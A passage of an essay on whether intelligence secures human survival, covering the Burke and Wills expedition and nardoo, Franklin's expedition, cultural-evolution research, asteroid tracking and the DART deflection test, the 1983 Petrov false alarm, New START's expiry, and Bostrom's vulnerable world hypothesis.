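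Mayr and Sagan disagreed about a very similar question. Sagan argued that any long-lived civilisation would have to learn to track and deflect asteroids, because natural selection would remove the ones that didn't. Mayr called this totally unrealistic and asked how the survivors of earlier impacts could have been selected for knowing electronics. Mayr's objection is right as a point about evolution. Animals survive an impact because they are small or live underground, and their descendants inherit those traits rather than an ability to track asteroids.

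People can skip the step that Mayr found impossible, however. They can study a crater, work out what made it and build a telescope, even though telescopes never helped their ancestors survive. A burrowing mammal might survive an asteroid impact, but preventing one takes intelligence, because deflecting an asteroid requires someone to understand what it is and where it is going.

Foresight helps only if it leads to action that works. The animal evidence gives some reason for caution, since innovation helped only where new behaviour could address the problem, and introduced birds did better when their starting numbers were larger. Humans also depend unusually little on individual brains for their flexibility. Most of what a person knows about staying alive in a difficult place came from other people, many of them from earlier generations, so brain size is an especially poor guide to what humans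 can survive.

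## Stranded explorers: intelligence without local knowledge

In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that humans spread across the planet because of cumulative culture, meaning know-how built up over generations that no single person could invent in a lifetime. Part of his evidence is that capable, well-equipped European explorers repeatedly ran out of supplies in places where other people were raising families. Many starved, though they should have worked out how to feed themselves if individual intelligence were what keeps humans alive. One of Henrich's main examples is the Australian expedition of Robert O'Hara Burke and William John Wills. Historians still disagree about what killed the two men, which affects how strongly the example supports his argument.

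### Starving on Cooper Creek

The expedition left Melbourne in August 1860 to cross the continent from south to north, with 25 men, 70 animals and around 21 tonnes of stores (Phoenix, 2017). Burke kept dividing the party so that he could travel faster. For the last stage, from Cooper Creek in the desert to the north coast, he took only Wills, John King and Charles Gray. They reached the tidal swamps behind the coast and turned back, and Gray died on the return journey. The other three reached Cooper Creek on the evening of 21 April 1861 and found that the men guarding their depot had left that day.

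They dug up the food the depot party had buried for them and set off for a distant cattle station, but one camel got stuck in a bog and the other collapsed. Without camels they couldn't carry enough water to cross the desert, so they had to live off the creek.

The Yandruwandha, whose country this was, ate fish and a kind of bread made from nardoo, a small fern with leaves like clover. Nardoo springs up on mudflats after rain, then dies and leaves the ground covered in hard spore cases a few millimetres across. In a chapter on the expedition in Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *The Yarli Project 2* (2023), the anthropologist Philip Clarke describes nardoo as a staple for hard times, because it remains plentiful in a drought.

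Wills's diary, *Journal of a trip from Cooper's Creek towards Adelaide* (1861), records that on 7 May the Yandruwandha gave him and Burke fish and nardoo until they could eat no more. The explorers wanted to make nardoo bread themselves, but according to *Narrative of John King*, which Alfred Howitt, the leader of the relief party, wrote down that year, they couldn't explain that they wanted to see where the seed came from. On 10 May, Wills went looking for a nardoo tree and didn't find one, because nardoo is a fern. A week later King noticed what he took for clover, looked closer and saw nardoo spore cases. The flat was covered in them, and Wills thought they could now support themselves for as long as they had to wait.

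The explorers found it easier to find nardoo than to prepare it. They had nothing to grind it with, so they boiled the spore cases whole until they came across a pounding stone in an empty shelter. Yandruwandha women swept up the cases with canegrass brooms, whereas Phoenix presumes that the explorers picked them up one at a time. Pounding was so slow that the explorers mixed the nardoo with their remaining flour, and when the flour ran out they ate mostly nardoo.

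In late May, Wills walked back to the depot to leave a note about the explorers' situation, and the Yandruwandha he met on the way fed him well. While he was away, a man took an oilcloth from the explorers' camp and Burke fired over his head. That night a large group arrived with cooked fish in nets. Burke knocked the nets out of their hands and told King to shoot. King said Burke was afraid that if he was too friendly, they would always be at the camp. After returning, Wills went to live with a Yandruwandha group to learn what he could from them, but they moved on within days. Phoenix can't tell whether Burke had driven them off, Wills had outstayed his welcome or they were due to move anyway. By Phoenix's count, the Yandruwandha gave Burke food on only seven of his last 71 days.

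From then on the three men weakened quickly. Wills wrote on 20 June that he could not understand nardoo, since it filled him up but came out looking much as it had gone in. In his last entry he recorded a pulse of 48 and described his arms and legs as nearly skin and bone, though he still had a good appetite. Burke and King left him some food and went to look for the Yandruwandha. Burke died within days, and when King came back he found Wills dead too.

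King followed footprints to a Yandruwandha camp. He shot crows and hawks to share with the group. After he cleaned and treated a woman's sore arm, she and her husband gave him nardoo every morning and evening. When the group hinted that he should go elsewhere, he pretended not to understand and followed them. He was still alive when Howitt's party arrived in September.

### Did nardoo poison them?

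The usual explanation today is that the explorers prepared nardoo wrongly. The plant contains thiaminase, an enzyme that breaks down thiamine (vitamin B1), and a lack of thiamine causes beriberi, a disease of the nerves and heart. According to the National Museum of Australia's *Burke and Wills*, the men died of malnutrition made worse by beriberi, while the Yandruwandha removed the enzyme through careful preparation. This explanation would support Henrich's argument, because intelligent men copied the visible part of a recipe, missed a step whose purpose nobody could see, and starved even though they ate their fill.

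But the people who proposed this explanation disagree about which step was missing. Phoenix traces the explanation to two sources. In a 1982 thesis, Bergin argued that the Yandruwandha made nardoo safe by baking it and that the explorers ate it as raw porridge. In 1994 the biochemists John Earl and Barry McCleary argued that baking did little to the enzyme. They thought the Yandruwandha weakened it by grinding the spore cases with water, while the explorers baked nardoo like a European grain.

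Earl and McCleary seem to be right about the heat. *Wernicke's encephalopathy*, a medical review, notes that cooking usually destroys thiaminases but that those in nardoo can withstand high temperatures. It also describes as speculation the idea that the explorers soaked their nardoo too little.

The Yandruwandha, however, ate nardoo both as baked cakes and as a paste. Howitt's diary, on the Burke & Wills Web archive, describes women cleaning the spore cases, pounding them between two stones and baking the flour as cakes. In Welch's *The Tragedy of Cooper's Creek*, a member of the same relief party describes women sprinkling water on the flour as they ground it, so that the paste ran down a groove in the stone into a wooden dish. The Yandruwandha gave the explorers both kinds, so neither version of the poisoning story fits what people on the creek were eating.

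Benny Kerwin, the last speaker of Yandruwandha, said that people ate the watery form with a mussel shell, never with a leaf or a piece of bark. This detail does fit Earl and McCleary's chemistry, because the enzyme needs a helper substance to work, and leaves and bark can supply it. If the chemistry is right, the rule protected people from an enzyme they could not detect.

The explorers also had too little nardoo. Wills put their supply at four to five pounds a day for the three men, or roughly 600 to 750 grams each. In 1985 Carl Raynor, a chemist at a state laboratory, analysed a small sample and found 128 kilocalories per 100 grams, which would have given each man about 770 to 960 kilocalories a day. Raynor estimated that each needed around 2.2 kilograms a day, three to four times what they had. One small sample is weak evidence, but unless the figure is badly wrong, the men would have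 starved even if they had prepared the nardoo perfectly.

Two other members of the expedition had already lived on nardoo. In late 1860, Myles Lyons and Alexander McPherson got lost while carrying messages to Burke. Dick, their Aboriginal guide, took them to local people and went back for help. Clarke writes that the two survived for weeks on a little nardoo flour a day, and that Lyons was baking it into cakes when the rescuers arrived. So nardoo baked by a European was not quickly fatal, at least to men who hadn't just walked to the north coast and back.

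Phoenix accepts that Burke and Wills had beriberi and that nardoo may have made it worse, but he doesn't think the evidence shows that it killed them. He points out that Wills's slow pulse and clear mind don't match the diagnosis, and that cold and hunger also played a part. His reading seems the most reasonable. It weakens the simple version of Henrich's example but supports a broader one, because the men lacked a whole way of living on the creek, including efficient gathering, fishing nets, other foods and people to share the work. Phoenix also rejects the popular idea that they died in a land of plenty. Even in a good season, the Yandruwandha relied on a food that took hours of pounding and provided little nourishment.

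### Franklin's men in the Arctic

In his last letter home, which his father published in *A Successful Exploration of Australia from Melbourne to the Gulf of Carpentaria* (1863), Wills compared his position with that of a cousin who had died with Sir John Franklin. Franklin had left Britain in 1845 with two ships, 129 men and more than a thousand books to find the Northwest Passage. According to National Geographic, a note left on King William Island shows that ice trapped the ships in 1846 and that the crew abandoned them in April 1848. By then 24 men were dead, and none of the remaining 105 got home.

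In 1854, the explorer John Rae reported Inuit testimony that the last survivors of the Franklin expedition had turned to cannibalism. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Shipwrecks From John Franklin's Doomed Arctic Expedition* recounts how Franklin's wife and her supporters dismissed his report. Researchers are still identifying the remains, and Blakemore (2026) reports the latest identifications in *DNA reveals 4 lost men from the doomed Franklin polar expedition*.

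The Netsilik Inuit, who lived in the same region, wore caribou and seal skins and taught their children where to find animals in each season. Henrich notes that Roald Amundsen spent two winters on King William Island from 1903 and came to no harm, having learned from the Netsilik how to dress and travel.

But Amundsen had a crew of six, while Franklin's men left their ships in a group of 105, already ill. Different researchers have blamed scurvy, lead poisoning or tuberculosis. Inuit skills might have saved some of them, but the country supported only small, scattered bands, and even skilled hunters might not have found enough seals for so large a group.

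### Testing the role of culture

Doomed expeditions can't separate a lack of knowledge from cold, illness and bad leadership, so researchers have also looked for evidence in experiments.

Esther Herrmann and colleagues (2007), in *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition*, gave the same set of tests to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged two and a half. Some tests covered physical problems, such as tracking a hidden reward, comparing quantities or choosing a tool. Others covered social ones, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze. On the physical tests, the children and the chimpanzees both got about 68% right, and the orangutans 59%. On the social tests, the children got about 74% right and the apes only 33% to 36%. Herrmann and colleagues concluded that humans start with a special talent for learning from others, rather than better general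 intelligence.

Frans de Waal and other primatologists objected that the comparison was unfair. The children were tested by a member of their own species with a parent close by, while the apes had to read the signals of a different species. That could explain part of the gap in the social tests, but not why the children were no better than chimpanzees at the physical ones. The children's age might explain that, since adult humans reason about physical causes far better than chimpanzees do. The experiment can't show how much of this later improvement comes from teaching and how much from brain development.

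In *Causal Understanding Is Not Necessary for the Improvement of Culturally Evolving Technology* (2019), Maxime Derex and colleagues tested whether people can improve a tool without understanding it. Participants, arranged in 14 chains of five, slid weights along a wheel's four spokes to make it roll down a track as fast as possible. Each person had five attempts, and the next person in the chain saw the last two arrangements and their speeds. The wheels got faster from one person to the next, but later participants were no better than earlier ones at predicting which of two wheels would be quicker.

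In another 14 chains, participants could also write down a theory for the next person. The theories didn't lead to faster wheels. A wheel's speed depends on how close the weights are to the centre and where the balance point is at the start. People who inherited a theory about one of these factors tended to explore it and neglect the other.

François Osiurak and colleagues (2021) disputed the result in *Technical Reasoning Is Important for Cumulative Technological Culture*. They repeated part of the experiment and found that understanding did increase along the chain as the wheel improved. They think researchers who emphasise copying have underrated technical reasoning, the ability to work out how physical things act on each other. Evidence from outside the laboratory falls between the two positions. Jacob Harris, Robert Boyd and Brian Wood (2021) questioned Hadza bow makers in Tanzania and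 found that the men understood some, but not all, of the mechanics of their bows.

In the wheel task, anyone can also see within seconds whether a change has worked, and a slow wheel does no harm. On Cooper Creek, a change of diet took days or weeks to show an effect, which the men could easily have confused with the effects of cold and exhaustion. People can improve a method without understanding it under those conditions, but it would probably take many people and many generations.

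### How a population can lose a skill

If know-how depends on copying, it can also disappear. Henrich modelled this in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004). In each generation, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person. Most of them end up worse, by an amount that typically equals α, which is larger for harder skills. Their results also vary, by an amount β, so a few learners get lucky or have a good idea and surpass the person they copied. With N learners, the average skill changes in each generation by

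−α + β(ln N + 0.577)

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying, and the second is the gain from having many learners, one of whom may do exceptionally well. Skill grows if the total is positive and declines if it is negative, so every skill has a minimum population. A skill needs about 83 learners if α is five times β, about 1,700 if it is eight times β, and about 12,400 if it is ten times β. In the model, a population of 4,000 would therefore keep the first two skills and gradually lose the third until only an easier version was left, even though nobody became less intelligent.

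Verdon's model of progress also depends on the number of minds at work. But in Henrich's version, the minds have to be in contact, and knowledge is gradually lost unless enough people keep learning it.

Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, perhaps 4,000 people lived there with one of the simplest toolkits on record. Archaeologists had found that bone tools became rarer over thousands of years and vanished about 3,500 years ago, around the time people stopped eating fish. Henrich proposed that the islanders were too few to maintain their more difficult skills.

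The anthropologist Dwight Read replied in 2006 that Tasmanians may instead have made sensible choices. They could have given up fish because other food gave a better return for the effort. He argued that among hunter-gatherers generally, tool complexity depends more on the demands of the environment than on population size. Other archaeologists link the bone points to making warm clothes, which people needed less after the ice age. In *Population Size Does Not Explain Past Changes in Cultural Complexity* (2016), Krist Vaesen and colleagues attacked the assumptions of models like Henrich's. For example, people in small societies often learn from their parents rather than from the best craftsman on the island. Henrich and his colleagues answered that the models concern how many people can learn from each other, not the total population.

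Other evidence suggests that the mechanism is real. In a 2013 experiment by Derex and colleagues, groups of up to 16 people were better than groups of two or four at keeping a complicated design for a virtual fishing net. The experiment shows that small groups can lose skills, but it doesn't show that Tasmanians did. Tasmanians also survived with their smaller toolkit. They lived in isolation for some 10,000 years, until British colonists brought violence and disease.

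### Pinker's cognitive niche

In *The Cognitive Niche* (2010), the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker builds on earlier work by John Tooby and Irven DeVore to argue that intelligence is central to human survival. He notes that almost everything humans eat comes from organisms that have evolved defences against being eaten. Plants have poisons and shells, and animals can run, hide or bite. These defences take many generations to evolve, but a human who understands causes can devise a trap, a poisoned arrow or a way of cooking out a toxin within one lifetime, before the plant or animal can evolve a response.

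Pinker doesn't think people do this alone. Know-how is especially worth sharing because the person who shares it still has it. Intelligence therefore made language and cooperation more valuable, and they made intelligence more valuable, so all three evolved together. A lone European starving in the desert doesn't contradict this theory, because it doesn't require one person to be able to reinvent everything.

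Pinker disagrees with Henrich about where good designs come from. In *How the Mind Works* (1997), he objects to treating ideas like genes that spread with random copying errors. He argues that people change ideas on purpose, to solve problems they have noticed, and judge what they hear before passing it on. On this view, somebody has to invent a tradition, and learners have to understand it well enough to tell its essential parts from the accidental ones. When the materials run out or the climate changes, somebody has to adapt it. His favourite example, in *Rationality* (2021), is the San of southern Africa, who track animals by reasoning from faint marks to what the animal must have done, and argue with each other about the evidence.

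Boyd, Richerson and Henrich replied in *The Cultural Niche* (2011) that people often depend on techniques they can't explain. Henrich's best example is bitter manioc, a root that contains cyanide. Tukanoan women in the Amazon grate, wash and separate it, then leave part of it for two days before baking. Boiling alone removes the bitterness and prevents immediate illness, but enough cyanide can remain to cause damage years later. Even a clever cook who judged each step by its visible results would drop the steps that remove the remaining cyanide.

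The manioc case shows that people can keep a practice going without understanding it, but those who created the practice may have understood it, and nobody can now find out what the first nardoo grinders were thinking. The good health of Howitt's relief party also gives Pinker some support. Clarke attributes it partly to Howitt's skill in the bush and partly to two Aboriginal guides, Sandy and Frank. Howitt also made sure that his men ate wild greens. His general competence was clearly of some use there, although he came in a milder season and with fresh supplies.

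### Could a cleverer newcomer have worked it out?

Some of the mistakes on Cooper Creek could have been avoided without local knowledge. When Burke's party left the depot, they buried a note saying where they had gone but didn't change the message carved on the tree above it. Two of the expedition's men came back on 8 May, saw the old message, assumed nobody had been there and left. Burke's party was then about 56 kilometres away. A new mark on the tree might have saved them, so more careful thinking could have been enough.

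A sharper newcomer might also have invented a broom, or calculated early on that nardoo would not support three people at the rate they were collecting it. Fish would have been harder. The Yandruwandha stretched finely woven nets across the waterholes overnight, and making one means knowing which plant gives good fibre and having weeks to work it. (The explorers did own some fish-hooks, but gave them to the Yandruwandha in exchange for a meal.)

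Nobody could have discovered thiamine in time. Christiaan Eijkman, the Dutch doctor who connected beriberi with polished rice, began by looking for a microbe, and *Infantile thiamine deficiency in South and Southeast Asia* reports that the vitamin was isolated 40 years after he observed sick chickens in 1886. But according to *A fresh look at thiamine deficiency*, surgeons in the Dutch East Indies had already noticed that 60% of Javanese sailors had beriberi, compared with 1% of Europeans who ate different food on the same ships. Changing the diet made the disease virtually disappear, even though its cause was still unclear.

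The equivalent on Cooper Creek was to notice that the Yandruwandha were healthy and to live with them as they did. Burke's party had about seven weeks between the loss of their last camel and Wills's final diary entry. That was far too little time to reinvent the Yandruwandha's way of life, but enough to join it. Wills saw this by early June, when he was already very weak. A more intelligent man might have seen it in April, while he could still hunt and do his share of the work.

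Even with a better understanding of nardoo, Wills would still have needed hosts willing to keep him and a companion who didn't shoot at them. King understood nardoo no better than Wills did, but he had a gun, some silver nitrate to treat a sore arm, and the nerve to stay when the Yandruwandha hinted that he should leave. If they had insisted, he would probably have died like the others.

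## Asteroids and nuclear weapons: natural and self-made danger

Burke and Wills had neighbours who already knew how to live on Cooper Creek, but no society has lived through a huge asteroid impact and handed down what it learned. Only a species that can work out an asteroid's path years in advance has any chance of changing it, so asteroids are the clearest case in which survival needs intelligence. Verdon says in the Manifold interview that civilisation has to advance technologically to persist, and he is right about this threat over a long enough period.

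The period is very long, though. Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Long-Range Consequences Of Interplanetary Collisions*, put the threshold for a global catastrophe at an asteroid about 1.5 kilometres wide. It would release as much energy as 100,000 megatons of TNT, wreck agriculture and probably kill more than a billion people, but Earth meets one only every few hundred thousand years. (This is the Carl Sagan who debated Mayr. Steven Ostro studied asteroids at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory.)

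### How an impact probability rises and falls

Astronomers spot an asteroid as a dot that moves against the stars from one image to the next. Every measurement of its position contains a small error, so at first many slightly different orbits fit the data. Computers project these orbits forward to the date when the asteroid comes near Earth. The impact probability is roughly the share of these orbits that end in a collision.

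The estimated impact probability often rises before it falls. Suppose the asteroid's possible positions form a line 1.27 million kilometres long, all equally likely, with Earth somewhere on it. Earth is about 12,700 kilometres wide, so the impact probability is 1%. New observations then shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres. If Earth is still on it, the probability rises to 3%, though the asteroid's path has not changed. Further observations shorten the line again, and in 97 out of 100 such cases Earth is no longer on it.

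The estimated chance that asteroid 2024 YR4 would hit Earth rose and then fell to almost zero within about two months of its discovery. ATLAS, a NASA-funded survey, found it from Chile on 27 December 2024, and automatic monitoring systems soon identified a possible impact on 22 December 2032. The asteroid is about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city but not to threaten civilisation. According to NASA's *Latest Calculations Conclude Asteroid 2024 YR4 Now Poses No Significant Threat* (2025), the probability reached 3.1% on 18 February 2025, the highest NASA had recorded for an object of that size or larger. It was 1.5% the next day, 0.28% the day after, and 0.004% within about a week of the peak. The European Space Agency's estimates peaked at 2.8%, and ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025) describes the rise and fall as well understood.

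That left a chance of about 4% that the asteroid would hit the Moon, which could have endangered satellites around Earth. Astronomers expected to wait until 2028 to observe it again. But de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026), in *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, found it with the James Webb Space Telescope in February 2026, when it was about 25 times dimmer than the faintest objects telescopes on the ground can follow. The new positions cut the uncertainty by a factor of 32. NASA (2026) now expects the asteroid to pass 21,200 kilometres from the Moon's surface, and de Wit and colleagues rule out a collision with Earth for the next hundred years.

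### Telescopes, money and old photographs

Astronomers have had the essential reasoning for calculating an asteroid's orbit from a handful of observations since 1801, when Carl Friedrich Gauss worked it out, but for most of that time they lacked the observations.

When Sagan and Ostro wrote, a few people with small telescopes had found about 100 of an estimated 2,000 kilometre-sized asteroids that cross Earth's orbit. A proposed survey called Spaceguard was expected to find more than 95% of them within 30 years, using six telescopes, for $300 million. In 1998 the US Congress gave NASA the goal of finding 90% of the large ones, and in 2005 it asked for 90% of those wider than 140 metres by 2020. NASA had found 90% of the large ones by about 2011. But funding for the smaller ones fell short of the request, and by 2025 astronomers had found fewer than half of them. They already knew how to find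 the rest, but NASA's infrared telescope for the job, NEO Surveyor, was due to launch in September 2027 at the earliest.

*Astrometric follow-up of near-Earth asteroid 2024 YR4* (Micheli, Devogèle and colleagues, 2026) describes what else the tracking required. The asteroid was fading as it moved away, so astronomers needed bigger telescopes each week. In mid-February a full moon stopped them for several days, and afterwards only some of the world's largest telescopes could see the asteroid. The International Asteroid Warning Network, which links observatories and space agencies, let observers share their plans so that they didn't waste scarce time on duplicates but could still check each other's results. The Hubble telescope couldn't help because, with only two gyroscopes in use, it could no longer point at that part of the sky.

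Agreed procedures mattered too. Space Daily's *On January 27, 2025, asteroid 2024 YR4 crossed the 1% impact-probability threshold* (2026) reports that the network formally warned the UN's space office two days after the crossing, under a protocol that nobody had used in the decade or more since its creation. The previous big scare was in 2004, when the 375-metre asteroid Apophis reached an impact probability of nearly 3%. It ended when somebody found the asteroid in images that an observatory had kept from three months before its discovery.

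Better surveys will soon find many more asteroids tens of metres wide, most of which fade from view quickly. De Wit and colleagues expect the bottleneck to shift from finding asteroids to making the follow-up observations needed to track them.

### Moving an asteroid

The simplest way to deflect an asteroid is to hit it with a spacecraft. This changes its speed only slightly, but the effect builds up over the years. A change of one centimetre per second adds up to about 315 kilometres in a year, and the actual shift is roughly three times that because the new orbit also takes a slightly different time to complete. After one year the asteroid is about 950 kilometres from where it would have been, which would rarely be enough to make it miss Earth. After ten years the shift is about 9,500 kilometres, compared with Earth's radius of 6,400.

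NASA tested the method on 26 September 2022 with the Double Asteroid Redirection Test, or DART. ETV Bharat's *Hera Probe Reveals Stadium-Sized Crater On Asteroid Hit By NASA Spacecraft* (2026) gives the spacecraft's weight as 500 kilograms and its speed as about 6.1 kilometres per second. The target, Dimorphos, is 151 metres wide and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. Neither was a danger to Earth. The pair made a good target because astronomers on the ground could time Dimorphos's orbit by watching the light dim whenever one asteroid passed in front of the other. A change in a path around the Sun would have taken much longer to measure.

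Dimorphos had taken 11 hours and 55 minutes to complete an orbit. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *ESA's Hera spacecraft captures images of asteroid impact crater* reports that the collision shortened this by 33 minutes, when NASA had required a change of only 73 seconds for the test to count as a success. Rubble flying backwards off the surface added to the push from the impact, like exhaust from a rocket.

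Nobody could have calculated that push reliably in advance, because it depends on the asteroid's internal structure. Even after the impact, scientists disagreed about whether Dimorphos had a crater, a new shape or no visible change. ESA's Hera spacecraft arrived in late 2026 to examine it. According to IT-Online's *Hera reveals stadium-sized crater from controlled asteroid impact* (2026), one whole face is now a flattened crater, the rest looks as it did before, Dimorphos is tumbling, and hundreds of boulders orbit the pair. Even a far more intelligent planner would have had to hit an asteroid to learn this.

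The test also shows how much warning people would need. DART changed Dimorphos's speed by about 2.7 millimetres per second. By the rough rule above, a change that small would take 25 years to shift an asteroid by one Earth radius. People had eight years' warning for 2024 YR4, and building a spacecraft and getting it there would have taken up part of that time. That asteroid has about a sixteenth of Dimorphos's volume, so the same blow would have moved it much further, unless it broke the asteroid up.

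Klotz is still right that no species has used its intelligence to prevent its own extinction, since nobody has deflected an asteroid that was going to hit Earth. But the objection is weaker after DART, because the remaining obstacles are mostly a lack of warning time, money and practice.

### The deflection dilemma

Sagan and Ostro (1994), in *Dangers of asteroid deflection*, raised a different worry, that whoever can push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth can also push a harmless one onto it. In their longer article they gave the example of 1991 OA, which a series of nuclear explosions totalling about 60 megatons could steer into Earth in 2070. Among the 100 or so large asteroids then known, only about one a century would come close enough for this. With all 2,000 catalogued, a suitable one would turn up every few years, so a survey meant to protect Earth would also identify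 more asteroids that could be used as weapons.

Sagan and Ostro put the natural risk of a civilisation-wrecking impact at about one in 5,000 per century. Even if deflection technology removed all of that risk, people would be worse off with it if the chance of misuse were greater than one in 5,000. Sagan and Ostro thought this quite possible in the century of Hitler and Stalin. They recommended paying for the survey but not building the means of deflection until somebody found an asteroid on its way, since there would probably be decades of warning. Comets from the outer solar system are an exception, because there might be only a few months' warning. Sagan liked to illustrate the problem with the ancient city of Camarina, which, as the magazine Skeptic retells it, drained a marsh to improve public health and so lost the barrier that had kept its enemies out.

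Founders Pledge's *Why we don't worry about asteroid weapons* replies that aiming an asteroid is much harder than deflecting one. A defender can push it in any direction that misses Earth, while an attacker has to hit one small target and keep the asteroid on course for months or years in full view. The intended victims could deflect it. An asteroid is also slow and works only once, a large one would harm the attacker's own country, and anyone able to redirect one could make a cheaper weapon.

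This seems convincing for governments that want a usable weapon, but less reassuring about the people who worried Sagan and Ostro most, those who want to kill as many others as possible. Founders Pledge answers that they would find biological weapons easier. That is probably true, but dangerous knowledge is still a threat even if asteroids are a poor way to misuse it.

### A false alarm in 1983

In 1908 an asteroid exploded over Siberia and flattened about two thousand square kilometres of forest. London Review of Books' *paradoxes of planetary defence* says the same event fifty years later might have set off a nuclear war. By then, a sudden explosion over Soviet territory could have looked like an attack.

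Nuclear weapons are a danger that only intelligence could have created. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, points out how implausible the Hiroshima bomb would seem to someone who didn't know the physics. The bomb worked by bringing together, in the right way, two lumps of material that were each light enough for a person to carry. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry and knew the US Navy's explosives well, was sure it would never go off.

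On 26 September 1983, 39 years to the day before DART hit Dimorphos, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on night duty at Serpukhov-15, a bunker near Moscow that received signals from satellites watching American missile fields. The journalist David Hoffman writes in *The Dead Hand* (2009) that shortly after midnight a siren went off and the screen showed a missile launch, followed by four more. Petrov had to tell his superiors whether the attack was real, and if it was, the Soviet leaders had only minutes to respond. Relations with the United States were terrible. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner and killed 269 people.

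Petrov reported the alert as a false alarm. He later explained that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, that the satellite system was new and he didn't trust it, and that ground radar showed nothing. Radar couldn't have detected the missiles for several more minutes, however. He put the odds that the alert was real at about fifty-fifty. Investigators eventually blamed sunlight reflecting off high clouds, which the satellite's sensors had registered as rocket exhaust.

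It is hard to say which part of this prevented disaster. Information helped, because an attack with only five missiles made little military sense. But wrong information had also caused the alarm, and if the same fault had shown 500 missiles, Petrov's best reason to doubt the alarm would have become a reason to believe it.

The procedures also both raised and limited the risk. The computer rated the warning as highly reliable, and an officer who simply followed that rating would have passed the warning on. But Petrov couldn't launch anything himself, and Pavel Podvig, who studies Russian nuclear forces, doubts that the Soviet leadership would have fired on a satellite warning alone. If he is right, the popular claim that one man saved the world is too strong.

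Petrov's character and training surely mattered. He had trained as an engineer, and he thought his colleagues, who were career soldiers, would have been more likely to report an attack. His superiors reprimanded him for not filling in the log. Luck mattered too, since he usually worked as an analyst and only occasionally took the commander's shift.

Petrov reasoned well from poor evidence, so intelligence helped. But it could help only because the system left room for a person's judgement and because he was willing to contradict the warning on his screen. If the missiles had launched automatically, even the most intelligent officer could have done nothing.

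More intelligence did later supply some of what was missing. Soviet engineers let operators check warnings against satellites in a different orbit, from which the same reflection would not look like a launch. This would support the claim that intelligence is enough for survival, except that the improvement came after the false alarm it should have prevented.

### Arms control after New START

People have also limited the weapons themselves. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in the mid-1980s and has roughly 12,000 now. New START, the last treaty limiting the long-range nuclear forces of the United States and Russia, took effect in 2011. It allowed each country 1,550 deployed warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers, with up to 18 inspections a year.

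Inspections under New START stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would respect the treaty's limits. In September 2025 President Putin offered to keep to them for another year if the United States did the same. President Trump preferred a new treaty, but none was ready when New START expired on 5 February 2026. The expiry removed the last binding cap on the two largest arsenals, while China was expanding its own. Some older arrangements remained, including the hotline between Washington and Moscow.

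Both governments understood nuclear weapons at least as well in 2026 as in 2011, and they had better satellites, faster computers and fifteen more years of research on verification. But they had lost much of the trust and political interest that had made the treaty possible. More intelligence might have helped them design a better treaty, but it's difficult to see how it would have got them to sign one unless it changed what the two leaders wanted.

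### Does only intelligence endanger its owner?

Klotz thinks nuclear weapons belong to a pattern he calls the existential risk paradox. An existential risk is one that could cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects. He argues that general intelligence may be the only biological strategy that creates such threats to the species that has it. Horseshoe crabs, for example, have never made anything that could drive them extinct. Humans took about 290,000 years to develop agriculture and only another 10,000 to develop nuclear weapons. He sees this as a predictable result of being able to understand and manipulate the world.

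A species can endanger itself without human intelligence. In 1944 the US Coast Guard put 29 reindeer on St Matthew Island in the Bering Sea. By 1963 the herd had grown to about 6,000 and eaten most of the lichen it needed in winter, and nearly all the animals soon starved. Cyanobacteria caused a far larger change more than two billion years ago, when they filled the air with oxygen. Oxygen was poisonous to much of the life around them, and some geologists think it also helped freeze the planet by destroying methane, a warming gas. Klotz mentions the change in the atmosphere but treats it as an achievement. Nielsen compares it to "grey goo", the imagined disaster in which tiny self-copying machines spread out of control.

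Still, only humans have developed several ways to endanger their whole species within a single lifetime. The reindeer were confined to one island, and the oxygen took millions of years to build up.

Intelligence also produces safeguards, such as coded locks on warheads, satellites that count missile silos, and hotlines, but Klotz argues that it produces dangers faster. The dates partly support him. Moscow and Washington set up their hotline 18 years after the first bomb and agreed to the first limits on long-range missiles after 27. DART came more than 40 years after the theory that an impact killed the dinosaurs was published in 1980. But because the nuclear arsenals grew enormously in the meantime and the number of asteroids did not, a pace that was good enough for asteroids could easily have been fatal with nuclear weapons.

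A safeguard can also create danger. The Soviet Union built satellites to warn of a surprise attack, and they once reported one that wasn't happening.

Nielsen quotes John von Neumann, a mathematician who had helped design the atomic bomb. In 1955 von Neumann argued that useful and harmful techniques lie too close together to separate, and that there is no general cure for the dangers of progress. He could specify only the human qualities needed: "patience, flexibility, intelligence".

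### Bostrom's urn

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most balls so far have been white, meaning beneficial, or some shade of grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

Bostrom's main example is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. A real bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes a large industrial effort to produce. He asks what would have happened if anybody could have set off a nuclear explosion by passing electricity through a metal object between two sheets of glass. Some people would have done it. The physicists who first split the atom didn't know beforehand that bombs would be hard to make, so humanity owes that protection to physics rather than to wisdom.

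The hypothesis is that, if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless civilisation leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". Bostrom uses this term for a world in which governments can't reliably stop individuals from doing terrible things, countries can't reliably solve global problems together, and people's motives vary so widely that almost any act will appeal to someone.

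Nobody knows what is left in the urn, so the absence of black balls so far is a weak counterargument. A better one is that whether a ball is black depends on what people have already drawn. Nielsen gives the example of missiles, which are much less dangerous if people have already built an effective shield. Similarly, a deadly germ does less harm in an immune population. He still thinks somebody will probably eventually discover "recipes for ruin" that a small group with ordinary resources could follow, and that even a perfectly obedient superintelligence would speed up their discovery.

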